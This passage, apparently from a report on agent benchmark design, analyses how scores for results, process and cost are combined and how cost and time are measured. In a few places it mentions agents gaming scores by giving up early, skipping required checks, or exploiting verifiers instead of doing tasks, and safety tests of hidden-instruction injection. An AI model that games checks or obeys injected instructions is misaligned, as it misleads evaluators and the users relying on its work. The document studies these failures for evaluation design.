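A measure can predict success or failure without being a good process check. Failed GAIA runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, but this may simply be because hard questions take more steps. On BFCL, failed runs are the shorter ones, because a round ends as soon as the agent produces anything other than a tool call, which stops many failed runs early. If a benchmark rewarded short runs because they tend to succeed, an agent could raise its score by giving up early.

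A process measure that predicted the outcome perfectly would add nothing to a benchmark that already checks the outcome. It would still be useful for stopping runs that are going to fail, or for choosing among attempts when the correct answer is unknown. For grading, the most valuable process checks are often those whose results differ from the outcome check's, provided that the rule being checked matters and graders can determine whether the agent broke it.

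Designers can sometimes do without a separate process check by adding tasks in which the missing step changes the result. If the refund benchmark included several impostors, an agent that skipped the identity check would pay the wrong people, and comparing the final records would reveal the error. This works only for dangers the designer can foresee and simulate. It also doesn't help with an agent that quotes one price and charges another, because no final record contains the price the customer heard.

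## One score or several: sums, gates, ratios and frontiers

A benchmark that measures result, process and cost can report three figures or combine them into one. A single score gives a clear ranking, but someone has to decide how much a skipped check or an extra dollar should count. Common ways to combine the measures are a weighted sum, a gate that sets the score to zero when the agent breaks a particular rule, and a ratio that divides the result by the resources used. A benchmark that keeps the measures separate can instead identify the frontier, which is the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

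### The refund runs, scored four ways

In the invented refund task, run A did the job properly and cost $0.40, run B skipped the identity check and cost $0.10, and run C followed the policy but never paid the refund and cost $0.30.

Suppose a designer weights the result at 0.6, the process at 0.2 and efficiency at 0.2. The process score is the share of the two required steps the agent completed, and efficiency is 1 − cost ÷ $0.50.

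| | Result | Process | Efficiency | Weighted sum | Sum with a gate on the identity check | Successes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Run B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0 | 10 |
| Run C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Run B has the higher weighted sum. It loses 0.1 points for skipping the identity check, but every 25 cents saved earns 0.1 points, and B cost 30 cents less than A. The designer has in effect valued an identity check at 25 cents, which few shops would accept if asked directly.

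The $0.50 in the efficiency formula matters as much as the weights. Any figure above $0.60 would put A first, and with $1, A would win by 0.92 to 0.88. A designer could easily pick this number without realising that it determines the ranking.

A gate on the identity check disqualifies B, so A ranks first. Successes per dollar instead gives B a score four times as high as A's.

A frontier compares agents without weighting the measures. An agent is on the frontier unless another agent is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the measures are result and cost, only B is on the frontier, because B was cheaper than both other runs and neither got a better result. Adding process as a third measure puts all three runs on the frontier, including C, which cost less than A and followed the policy more closely than B. But C never paid the refund, so a reader still has to set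 some minimum requirements before choosing.

### Weighted sums

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, use a simple weighted sum. Their 200 tasks come from real user sessions on DuMate, an agent platform, and ask for things like reports, spreadsheets, slides and code. The score for a task is

F = 0.3P + 0.7J,

where P is the share of fixed checks that the agent's files pass, and J is an LLM judge's rating of their quality from 0 to 1. Both parts grade the finished work. Time and tokens appear in a separate table and don't affect the score.

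Giving the judge 70% of the score is easier to defend because about 93% of the fixed checks test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains certain required content, and a poor report can pass all of those. But this weighting also lets a good impression make up for a serious fault. A typical task has about six fixed checks, so an agent that fails one loses about five points out of 100. Some of these checks test whether the agent left protected files intact, and an agent that damaged one could earn the points back by writing a slightly better report.

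Because Niu and colleagues publish P and J separately, readers can try other weights. They tested five agent programs, each with the same four models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode passes the most fixed checks but comes fourth overall because its judge score is the lowest of the five. It would move up to third if the fixed checks had a weight of 37% instead of 30%, and would need a weight above 85% to come first. The choice of weight therefore affects the middle of this ranking but hardly affects the top. DuMate itself ranks first with every model, though the tasks come from its own users, which may give it an advantage.

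Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MobilePA-Bench*, test agents that plan tasks on a simulated phone. Their overall score has four parts:

- tool use (50%)
- memory, meaning the use and upkeep of stored facts about the user (20%)
- skills, which are written procedures that the agent can load and follow (20%)
- sub-agents, meaning the handing over of work to specialised agents (10%)

They say they based the weights on the number of tasks of each type and their own judgement of how complex and difficult those tasks are. They did not measure what users value.

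To see how much the weights matter, they recalculated the ranking twice, once with equal weight for the four parts and once with equal weight for every test. The top six models stayed in the same order both times, but other weights could change it. If the share for sub-agents rose from 10% to 23% and the other three shrank in proportion, Claude Fable 5 would overtake GPT-6 Astra for first place. A company whose assistant mostly delegates work might reasonably choose such a weight.

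A measure's weight also differs from its influence on the ranking. Tool use accounts for half the score, but the 13 models in the main table span only 7.3 points on tool use, compared with 39.5 on skills. After weighting, the gap between the best and worst models is 3.7 points on tool use and 7.9 on skills. GPT-6 Astra ranks first because of its skills score, which is about ten points higher than Claude Opus 5's, while Opus 5 is better at tool use and at working with sub-agents. A designer who wants tool use to decide the ranking would have to give it far more than half the weight or write tool-use tasks that separate the models better.

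### Gates

A weighted sum lets an agent compensate for any fault, whereas a gate doesn't. The best-known example in this group of benchmarks comes from Ye and colleagues, whose formula is

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

Completion is the weighted share of the task's rubric that the agent satisfied. Safety is 1 if the agent obeyed every forbidden-action rule and 0 if it broke any. When testers make tools fail at random, robustness is the share of the affected tool types that the agent later got to work. If an agent completes 90% of a task and recovers from faults in one of two tool types, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. If it also emails someone it shouldn't, it scores 0.

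When no tool fails, robustness counts as 1. Ye and colleagues injected no faults in their main experiment, so by this formula every safe run starts with 0.2 points. An agent that did nothing would score 0.2, more than one that finished the work but sent one forbidden email. That ordering suits jobs where mistakes are serious and doing nothing is harmless, but not monitoring a hospital ward, where doing nothing can be the worst mistake.

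The free 0.2 also makes passing easier, because an agent can reach the pass mark of 0.75 with 69% completion. If completion had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, 50% would be enough. Ye and colleagues recalculated their results with completion weights from 0.5 to 1. The ranking by average score barely changed, but the ranking by pass^3 changed more because the new weights moved borderline trials across the pass mark.

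In a separate experiment they did inject faults, and repeated trials showed the effect clearly. When each call to a simulated service had a 60% chance of a fault, Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 77% of the general tasks at least once in three trials, compared with 81% without faults. The share it passed in all three trials fell from 70.8% to 56.5%. An operator probably learns more from these figures than from a robustness term that makes up a fifth of the score.

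*ClawEnvKit* uses the same formula for 1,040 automatically generated tasks and makes a quarter of the tool calls fail. Every agent in its results scores 100% for robustness, so this part of the score doesn't separate them. The LLM judge's weight is capped at 55% of the completion score, which limits it to 44% of the whole score. But because robustness doesn't vary, that 44% is more than half of the part that varies among runs that pass the gate.

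The gate itself has a large effect on the rankings:

| Agent | Tasks without a violation | Completion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 93.3% | 48.9% | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.3% | 49.7% | 52.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness | 94.7% | 64.1% | 67.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in the NemoClaw harness | 87.5% | 74.2% | 69.0 |

GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, ranks above Claude Opus 4.6 because it breaks fewer rules, although it completes slightly less of the work. Among the nine set-ups tested with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the NemoClaw harness has the highest score despite having the most violations.

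This happens because the gate works on one task at a time. Good work can't make up for a violation on the same task, but it can make up for one on another task, since the benchmark averages over all the tasks. A company that can't accept an agent that breaks a rule on one task in eight would also need a limit on the overall violation rate.

Gates also magnify checking errors, because a mistaken gate removes the whole score for a task, whereas a mistaken deduction in a weighted sum removes only a few points. The *ClawEnvKit* gate can close when a prohibited word appears in the agent's output, so an agent might lose all its points for explaining what it had refused to do. The forbidden-action rules of Ye and colleagues look safer in this respect, since human reviewers upheld every disputed violation.

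It helps to use a gate only where the rule is mandatory. Zhu and colleagues run each of their skills tasks in two versions. In one, the agent has to load a suitable written procedure before doing anything else, and it fails if it doesn't. In the other, the agent also has ordinary tools that may be enough for the job, so they drop the gate and accept any valid solution, with or without the procedure.

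### Ratios

Dividing an agent's score by the resources it used gives a measure of efficiency, but this ratio can reward an agent that fails while using very little. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates two such ratios, dividing the average score by the number of attempts in one and by the number of tokens in the other. The benchmark has 138 tasks across 32 long scenarios, such as building a board game step by step. When an agent's work falls short, a language model playing the user tells it which criteria it missed and why, and the agent can try again.

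Dividing the score by the number of attempts leaves the ranking almost unchanged, because the models all averaged between 1.46 and 1.79 attempts. Token use varies much more, from 1.2 million to 4.1 million per scenario, so dividing by it changes the ranking substantially. The table shows four of the nine models, with both ratios calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Average score | Tokens per scenario | Score per million tokens | Tasks passed | Tasks passed (%) per million tokens |
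|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 44.3% | 1.2 million | 37 | 31.3% | 26 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 27.0% | 1.2 million | 23 | 9.4% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 3.4 million | 17 | 53.1% | 16 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.4% | 4.1 million | 11 | 40.6% | 10 |

Qwen-3-235B has the lowest average score of the nine models but a higher score per token than GPT-5.2, which has the highest average. Most of Qwen's points are partial credit for tasks it didn't pass. A task counts as passed if it reaches 60% within two rounds of feedback, and GPT-5.2 passed more than five times as many tasks as Qwen. GPT-5.2 is also well ahead on pass rate per token. The choice of numerator can therefore matter more than the decision to use a ratio. Partial credit is a poor numerator for most purposes, because two half-finished games are not a substitute for one that works.

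*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures score per step. It tests agents on a simulated computer containing the emails, bank transactions and travel bookings of Michael Scott, the office manager in the sitcom *The Office*. GPT-5.5 completed 29.3% of the 184 tasks perfectly and earned 54.1% of the available credit, while GPT-5.4 mini completed 19.0% perfectly and earned 48.8%. But GPT-5.4 mini had the higher score per step, at 1.65 compared with 1.45 for GPT-5.5.

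That result also depends on how the ratio is averaged. Dividing each model's average credit by its average number of steps gives 1.18 for GPT-5.5 and 1.12 for GPT-5.4 mini, which reverses the order. The published figures are probably averages of a separate ratio for each task, which gives very short runs a lot of influence. Suppose an agent gets 100 points on each of two tasks, one in 2 steps and the other in 98. The ratios are 50 and about 1, which average 25.5, but dividing total points by total steps gives 2.

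Multiplying the result by an efficiency factor avoids some of these problems. For instance, a benchmark could compare the agent with a person and use

score = result × min(1, h ÷ a),

where h is the number of actions that a skilled person needs and a is the number that the agent took. A failed run then gets nothing, however short it was, and an agent gains nothing by taking fewer actions than the person.

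The human call count has to come from someone who did the job properly, though. In the refund example, A made 12 tool calls and B made 5. If the person needed 9, A scores 0.75 and B scores 1, so B again scores higher by skipping the identity check. If the person followed the policy and needed 12, both runs score 1 and can be ranked by whether they included the identity check.

### A frontier of 19 models

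*WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) reports score, cost and time separately for 19 models. Its 60 tasks include scheduling meetings by email, writing code for an undocumented program and clipping the goals from a football video. The agents use real tools and run in real harnesses, mainly OpenClaw.

The grading combines three methods. Fixed rules check the files that the agent produced, for example whether a number is right or two files are identical. The grader also checks logs from the email, calendar and chat services to see what the agent did there, and searches the transcripts of safety tasks for dangerous actions. GPT-5.4 judges work that rules can't, such as posters and written reports. GPT-5.4 is also one of the 19 contestants, but the marks it gave were close to those of two human graders on a sample of five tasks.

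Seven models are on the frontier for cost and accuracy:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Rank by score per dollar | Best choice if a completed task is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | $1.29 | 5.5 | 18th | over $16.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.2% | $0.63 | 4.4 | 15th | $3.80 to $16.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | $0.33 | 5.8 | 10th | $1.97 to $3.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.7% | $0.20 | 10.1 | 5th | $0.91 to $1.97 |
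| GLM 5 | 42.6% | $0.19 | 6.2 | 4th | $0.80 to $0.91 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | $0.12 | 9.2 | 1st | $0.36 to $0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.8% | $0.11 | 6.8 | 2nd | never |

When the models are ranked by score per dollar, MiniMax M2.7 comes first and Claude Opus 4.7, which has the highest score, comes second from last. MiniMax's lead over Kimi K2.5 is so small that rounding the costs to whole cents could account for it. Grok 4.20 Beta has the lowest score of the 19 models (19.3%) but gets more points per dollar than GPT-5.5.

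The last column is calculated from the published figures using the same utility rule as the adjusted score, V × score − cost, where V is the value of a completed task. This assumes that partial credit is worth a proportional share of V. Opus 4.7 costs 66 cents more per task than GPT-5.5 and scores 4 points higher, so switching to it pays off if V is more than $16.50. If V is below about 36 cents, no model is worth running.

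As V rises from zero, the model with the most points per dollar is the first one worth using, so it is the right choice for work that is barely worth doing. For tasks like the expert ones that Patwardhan and colleagues costed at an average of $361 in wages, the best model by the same calculation ranks 18th on score per dollar.

The cost of checking runs, which also matters for cost per success, changes the ratio just as much. If someone spends a dollar's worth of time reviewing each run, GPT-5.4 has the most points per dollar and MiniMax M2.7 falls to eighth. The frontier stays the same because the extra dollar raises every model's cost by the same amount.

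One weakness of a frontier is that small differences can decide which models are on it. MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 43.0% at $0.21 and isn't on the frontier, because DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.7 points more and cost a cent less. When Ding and colleagues repeated the benchmark three times with four of the models, the standard deviation of the overall score was between 0.7 and 1.9 points, so MiMo could easily score higher in a repeat. Another weakness is that each added measure can let more models in. If time counts as well, Grok 4.20 Beta joins the frontier because it is the fastest, at 1.6 minutes per task.

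Every entry also describes a model in one harness. Ding and colleagues ran four of the models in three other harnesses. MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9% in Claude Code and 48.1% in Hermes Agent. Its OpenClaw result is far from the frontier, but its Hermes result, at $0.26 per task, would be on it. MiniMax M2.7 scored 35.8% at $0.06 per task in OpenAI's Codex harness, which would displace both Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax's own OpenClaw entry from the frontier. A buyer who can choose the harness needs a frontier of model and harness combinations, but nobody has tested most of them.

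Speed already affects the accuracy scores. Each task has a time limit of between 5 and 20 minutes, after which the software stops the agent and grades whatever it has produced. With medium-length thinking, GPT-5.4 scored 52.6% and ran out of time on 7 tasks. With long thinking, it ran out of time on 15 and scored 45.0%. In another test, doubling the usual time limit raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.3% to 56.5%. Adding time as a separate axis would therefore penalize a slow model twice for the same delay.

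Finally, the accuracy axis is itself a weighted sum. Ten of the 60 tasks test safety, for example whether the agent refuses to obey instructions hidden in a document, and each counts as much as any other task. GPT-5.4 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost ten points overall, but averaged over three runs, it scored 38% on the safety tasks and Gemini scored 44%. Keeping cost separate doesn't reveal this, so a reader has to look at the scores by category.

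### What readers need besides the total

Publishing the separate parts of a score can change how a reader interprets a failure. Qwen-3.8-Max failed 101 of the 376 memory tasks of Zhu and colleagues. In 66 of these, it didn't meet the memory requirements, for instance because it didn't look up facts it needed. In the other 35, it met them but still failed the task. A developer who saw only the 73% success rate wouldn't know which problem to work on first.

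The parts also let readers replace a scoring rule they disagree with. Ye and colleagues give every violation a zero but record its type. A reader who thinks closing a support ticket too early is less serious than emailing a stranger can give early closing a smaller penalty in the released data, without rerunning any agents.

A gated score can't be calculated from separate averages for results and rule-following, because it depends on whether each run met both requirements. Suppose two agents each get the right result in half of their runs and follow the rules in half of their runs. The first does both in the same runs, so it passes 50% of the time. The second gets the right result only when it breaks the rules, so it never passes.

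## What cost, token and time figures measure

The cost axis of a frontier depends on choices, as the accuracy axis does, even though it looks more objective. A dollar figure depends on both the agent's behaviour and the provider's prices, so it can change even when the agent does exactly the same thing. Token counts avoid that problem but are hard to compare between models. Elapsed time depends partly on how busy the provider's servers were during the run.

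### How the bill adds up

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, test coding agents on 350 real issues from 43 public software projects. They calculate the cost of each model call as

cost = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ 1,000,000,

with amounts in tokens and prices in dollars per million tokens. New input is text that the provider has to process from scratch. Cached input is text from an earlier call that the provider has kept in processed form and sells at a discount. Because a harness resends the conversation at every call, most of an agent's input can be cached.

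Their best result came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the Hermes Agent harness, which solved 81.7% of the issues for $36. The table below recalculates that cost from the published token counts and gives two other prices for the same tokens. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, and the last column assumes no caching.

| | Tokens | Peak prices | Off-peak prices | Peak prices, no caching |
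|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 42 million | $12.50 | $6.30 | $12.50 |
| Cached input | about 1,307 million | $7.80 | $3.90 | $392.00 |
| Output | 13 million | $16.00 | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| Total | | $36.30 | $18.20 | $420.50 |

The agent does the same work in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues use peak prices throughout so that the result doesn't depend on when they ran the test. This makes the comparison fair, but peak hours cover only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so many users would pay less.

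The harness affects how much of the input is cached. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the harnesses OpenClaw and nanobot each used about 1.33 billion input tokens and nearly 10 million output tokens. OpenClaw's run cost $87 and nanobot's $175, because 97% of OpenClaw's input came from the cache, compared with 65% of nanobot's. Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 publishing input and output token counts, but these are almost the same for both harnesses, so readers also need to know how much of the input was cached.

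Price changes can also look like changes in efficiency. In OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 70.3% of the issues for $8.20, and its successor V4.1-Flash solved 79.8% for $50. The older model's tokens would have cost about $25 at the newer model's peak prices, so higher prices roughly tripled the cost and heavier token use then doubled it.

### Tools, restarts and failed attempts

The formula covers only model calls. The full cost would also include any paid tools, such as web search, and the machines that run the agent's code. Zheng and colleagues had no search fees because they blocked internet access during the tasks, but their totals leave out the cost of the computer that ran the harnesses. Some benchmarks also use one model to play the customer and another to grade the result. A tester pays for both, but a company using the agent wouldn't pay for the simulated customer, so these costs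 should be listed separately.

Failed attempts belong in the total, and they can account for most of it. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models answering directly, without tools, with the same models in three harnesses. On 587 very hard questions, Gemma in the OpenCode harness used 0.6% fewer output tokens than Gemma answering directly. But it got 140 answers right instead of 164, so it used 16.5% more output tokens per correct answer.

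On the same questions, OpenClaw's correct attempts used fewer tokens on average than correct direct answers, so a tester who averaged only the successes would have called it efficient. But its unsuccessful attempts accounted for 90% of its output, and the longest tenth of its attempts accounted for 62% without producing a single correct answer. Across all attempts, OpenClaw used 64% more output tokens per correct answer than the model on its own.

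Cost totals can easily leave out crashed runs. When a run crashes and the tester repeats it, *AlphaDiana* keeps both records but uses the latest one in its reports, so that the crash doesn't count as an extra attempt. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a cost total based only on the latest records would omit the tokens paid for in the crashed run.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest effort to measure agents' costs consistently is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team led from Princeton released in October 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. One program runs all the benchmarks, records every model call and calculates the cost, using prices from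 24 September 2025 that are easy to update.

At those prices, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 but only 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a million output tokens cost $75 with Opus but 40 cents with Flash. An expensive model that uses few tokens can therefore be on the frontier for accuracy and tokens but far from the frontier for accuracy and dollars. Kapoor and colleagues publish both frontiers.

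They found that higher spending often brought little gain in accuracy. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Asking a model to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 trials, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website in November 2026. It lists the three most accurate agents on each benchmark along with their costs. These are four of the nine lists, reduced to the most accurate agent and the costliest:

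| Benchmark | Most accurate | Costliest of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| USACO (programming contests) | GPT-5: 69.1%, $117 | GPT-5: 69.1%, $117 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74.5%, $178 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.5%, $562 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (bug fixing) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 72.0%, $464 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.0%, $1,351 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | GPT-5: 42.3%, $171 | Claude Sonnet 4: 39.3%, $1,610 |

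On eight of the nine benchmarks, the most expensive of the three agents is no more accurate than a cheaper one in the list. The exception is USACO, where the most expensive agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 appears in five lists and is the most expensive each time. The widest cost gap between equally accurate agents is on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where o3 and o4-mini both scored 9.2% but cost $111.11 and $1.74 respectively. They used different harnesses, so the model alone may not explain the gap.

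Some of these comparisons depend on small differences in accuracy. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so the gap of four percentage points between Sonnet and Opus is two tasks. Most of the cost differences are too large to be due to chance, although on ScienceAgentBench the most expensive agent misses the frontier by five cents and three percentage points.

Grading errors also distort cost per success. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87.16. After people corrected the grading, its score rose to 95.5%. The total cost was unchanged, so the cost per success fell by almost a fifth. The Princeton team now considers that benchmark solved. The team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the HAL frontiers are mainly a record of 2025.

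### Newer evidence on spending and accuracy

Two benchmarks from 2026 give costs for more recent models. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 models once each in OpenClaw. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the same harness on 281 tasks rebuilt from employees' sessions with an internal OpenClaw system.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks solved | Cost of the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
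| Claw-SWE-Bench | GPT-5.5 (top score) | 78.0% | $1,399 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.1% | $1,082 |
| | MiMo-v2.6-flash | 74.6% | $22.30 |
| | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 70.3% | $8.20 |
| RealClawBench | Claude Opus 4.7 (top score) | 65.8% | $46.54 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | $61.87 |
| | MiMo V2.5 Pro | 60.1% | $11.87 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | $1.35 |

On the coding issues, GPT-5.5 solved 27 more than DeepSeek-V4 Flash and cost $1,391 more, or about $52 for each extra issue. A company that pays engineers to fix bugs might accept that. But MiMo-v2.6-flash solved 15 more than DeepSeek for only $14 more. Compared with MiMo, GPT-5.5 solved 12 more issues at about $115 each.

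DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then scored 79.8% in the same harness for $50, which removed the trade-off between score and cost, at least on this benchmark. It solved only about six more issues than GPT-5.5, which could be luck, but GPT-5.5 cost 28 times as much. Even with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in every run, spending more on a different harness didn't reliably raise the score. ZeroClaw solved 76.1% for $99, while Hermes Agent solved more for $36. *WildClawBench* also found large harness effects.

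Extra spending brings larger gains on RealClawBench. Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 16 more tasks than MiMo V2.5 Pro for an extra $35, or roughly $2 per additional task, and the two cheapest models trail the leader by at least 20 points. GPT-5.5 was worse value than Opus, since it cost a third more and scored slightly lower.

Cost also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus each cost nearly 20 times as much per task on Claw-SWE-Bench as on RealClawBench, so a buyer can't use the cost per task on one kind of work to estimate it for another.

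Measuring cost in output tokens instead of dollars also changes which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the fewest output tokens of the 11 models on the coding issues but had the second-highest cost in dollars. Among those 11 models, only Opus and GPT-5.5 are on the frontier when cost is measured in output tokens, while DeepSeek-V4 Flash and MiMo-v2.6-flash are also on it when cost is measured in dollars.

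### Why elapsed time is harder to compare

A trial's elapsed time includes the wait for the provider to accept each request, the time the model takes to write, the time its tools take to run, and any delay while the harness schedules the next step. Only some of this time depends on the agent's behavior. An agent that behaves the same way can take longer when the provider is busy or when the tester runs many trials at once on the same servers.

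Token counts are a poor substitute for timing. On competition mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen in the OpenCode harness wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens than Qwen answering directly, but took 49.6% longer. On science questions, Gemma in ZeroClaw wrote more tokens than Gemma answering directly, but finished sooner.

The timings describe what happened in those runs and can't isolate how much delay each harness adds. Some of the Gemma runs took place on different dates and used different servers, and the load, the number of simultaneous runs and the points at which the clock started and stopped weren't fully matched.

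The same doubt applies to Claw-SWE-Bench, although Zheng and colleagues always ran three trials at a time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent wrote about a quarter as many output tokens as OpenClaw but took 839 seconds per issue, compared with OpenClaw's 566. The published averages don't show whether GenericAgent is slow or the provider was busier during its runs.

The choice of average matters too, because a few trials run for a very long time. Zhou and colleagues compared 6,848 matched attempts per system and found a different winner on each statistic:

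| System | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering directly | 683 s | 429 s | **1,124 s** |
| OpenClaw | 577 s | 265 s | 1,635 s |
| OpenCode | 531 s | **217 s** | 1,450 s |
| ZeroClaw | **513 s** | 259 s | 1,190 s |

A typical OpenCode user waits half as long as someone using the model directly, but one OpenCode attempt in ten takes over 24 minutes. An operator who promises answers within 20 minutes would care more about the last column.

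Time limits can lower measured accuracy when a model's provider is slow. Lv and colleagues rescored their runs under different limits and got average pass rates of 53.3% at 300 seconds, 55.8% at 600 and 56.2% at 900. The top four models stayed in the same order, so their usual limit of 600 seconds seems long enough for ranking, though a slower provider could change that.

The time taken to run a whole benchmark is a separate measure from the speed of the agents. HAL cut the running time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, without making any agent faster.

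### Missing counts and false zeros

Missing token counts can bias cost comparisons. *AlphaDiana* lacks some token counts for 11 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Random gaps would be harmless, but runs that crash or time out may be more likely to lose their records. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues had to drop four questions because ZeroClaw's counts were missing, and ZeroClaw had failed all four. Dropping those questions for every system compares them all on the same questions, but it can still make ZeroClaw look better by removing its failures.

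The public cost data for *ClawProBench* has 100 rows, of which 90 have a cost above zero. Some provider prices were unavailable, and the data use zeros as placeholders for them. Blanks would be better, because software treats a zero as a price. Sorting the rows from lowest to highest cost would put these entries first, and a program that draws a frontier of cost and accuracy would include the most accurate of them. The rows total $3,156, an average of $32 with the zeros included or $35 without them.

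*ClawProBench* also shows that an efficiency measure can have no effect. Its score includes a penalty for making more tool calls than the designer's estimate of the optimum, whatever those calls cost. On its fixed set of 68 tasks, the top 15 entries have the same score to four decimal places with and without the penalty, so a reader who saw only the formula would wrongly assume that efficiency had influenced the ranking.

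Its proposed rules for leaderboard entries are more useful. They would require each row to include the model version and provider, the date, the harness version, the settings, the time limit, the retry policy and any failed runs. Each row would also include token counts, elapsed time where available, the source of the prices and what a zero means. The harness version matters because the number of tasks that one model passed in all three trials ranged from 15 to 25 across four releases of OpenClaw between March and June 2026.

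### What a benchmark has to report

To reproduce an efficiency figure, or at least find out why a new one differs, a reader needs at least the following:

- new input, cached input and output tokens for each trial, and the number of trials without a count
- the price list, its date, and any peak or off-peak rates
- whether the total includes failed trials, restarts, paid tools, simulated users and graders
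- the exact model, provider, harness version, reasoning setting and limits
- the number of repeated runs and how much their costs varied
- for elapsed time, when the clock started and stopped, how many trials ran at once, and on what hardware or service

Cost, token and time figures can depend on the provider even when the model's name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers such as OpenRouter could serve versions with different levels of compression. Zheng and colleagues sent all their requests through OpenRouter but calculated costs from developers' or cloud providers' official prices, so their dollar figures are standardised estimates that could differ from an actual invoice.

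Repeated runs matter because costs vary even at fixed prices, so a 10% saving in one run could easily be chance. GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw cost $291 in the single run for the model comparison but averaged $338 over three runs in the harness comparison.

With these records, a reader can choose the unit that suits the question:

| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| What would this agent cost to use now? | Dollars per success at current prices, including tools, failures and review |
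| Does a new harness make the same model more economical? | New input, cached input and output tokens per success |
| Which of several models is the better buy? | Accuracy and dollars, with every model priced on the same date |
| Are agents getting more efficient from year to year? | Tokens for the same model, or dollars at both old and new prices for different models |
| How long will a user wait? | Median and 90th-percentile time under a stated load |

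Token counts are most useful for comparing agents that run on the same model. Different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. Dollar costs put different models on one scale, but they also include the provider's profit margin and any discounts.

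## What task-specific verifiers cost to write and maintain

Besides paying to run the agents, a benchmark's developers have to write a verifier for each task, test it, and repair it when it goes wrong. The developers of OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, spent twice as much effort per task on the verifier as on the task, according to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026). Even so, audits of published benchmarks keep finding verifiers that pass wrong work or fail correct work, and the resulting scoring errors can be larger than the gaps between the leading agents.

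### Valid tasks and valid verdicts

A wrong score can come from a bad task or a bad verifier, and the two need different fixes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025), defines validity separately for each. A task is valid if agents with the ability it is meant to test can complete it and agents without that ability can't. A verdict is valid if the verifier passes a trial exactly when the agent has done the task.

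The refund task would be invalid if the refund tool were broken, because even a perfect agent would fail, or if the agent could read the answer key. The verdict would be invalid if the verifier accepted only one of the two permitted ways to identify the customer. Rewriting the verifier would fix only this last problem.

For tasks, the checklist recommends that designers remove everything left over from earlier trials, keep the answers away from the agent, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. It also recommends writing a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task is possible, and looking closely at odd results. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

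The advice on verdicts depends on how the verifier reaches them. A text match has to accept equivalent wordings and reject an answer that puts "not" in front of the right one. A comparison of records needs an answer key that lists every end state a successful agent could reach, and it should also check records that ought to stay unchanged. An LLM judge needs evidence that it is accurate and that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again.

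Seven of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist had flawed verdicts, seven had flawed tasks, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its automatic tests missed too many kinds of input. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The agent that returned nothing passed the tasks in which the customer wants something the airline doesn't allow, without reading the airline's rules. An agent can also pass some verifiers by exploiting the check instead of doing the task.

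### Writing the check for the refund task

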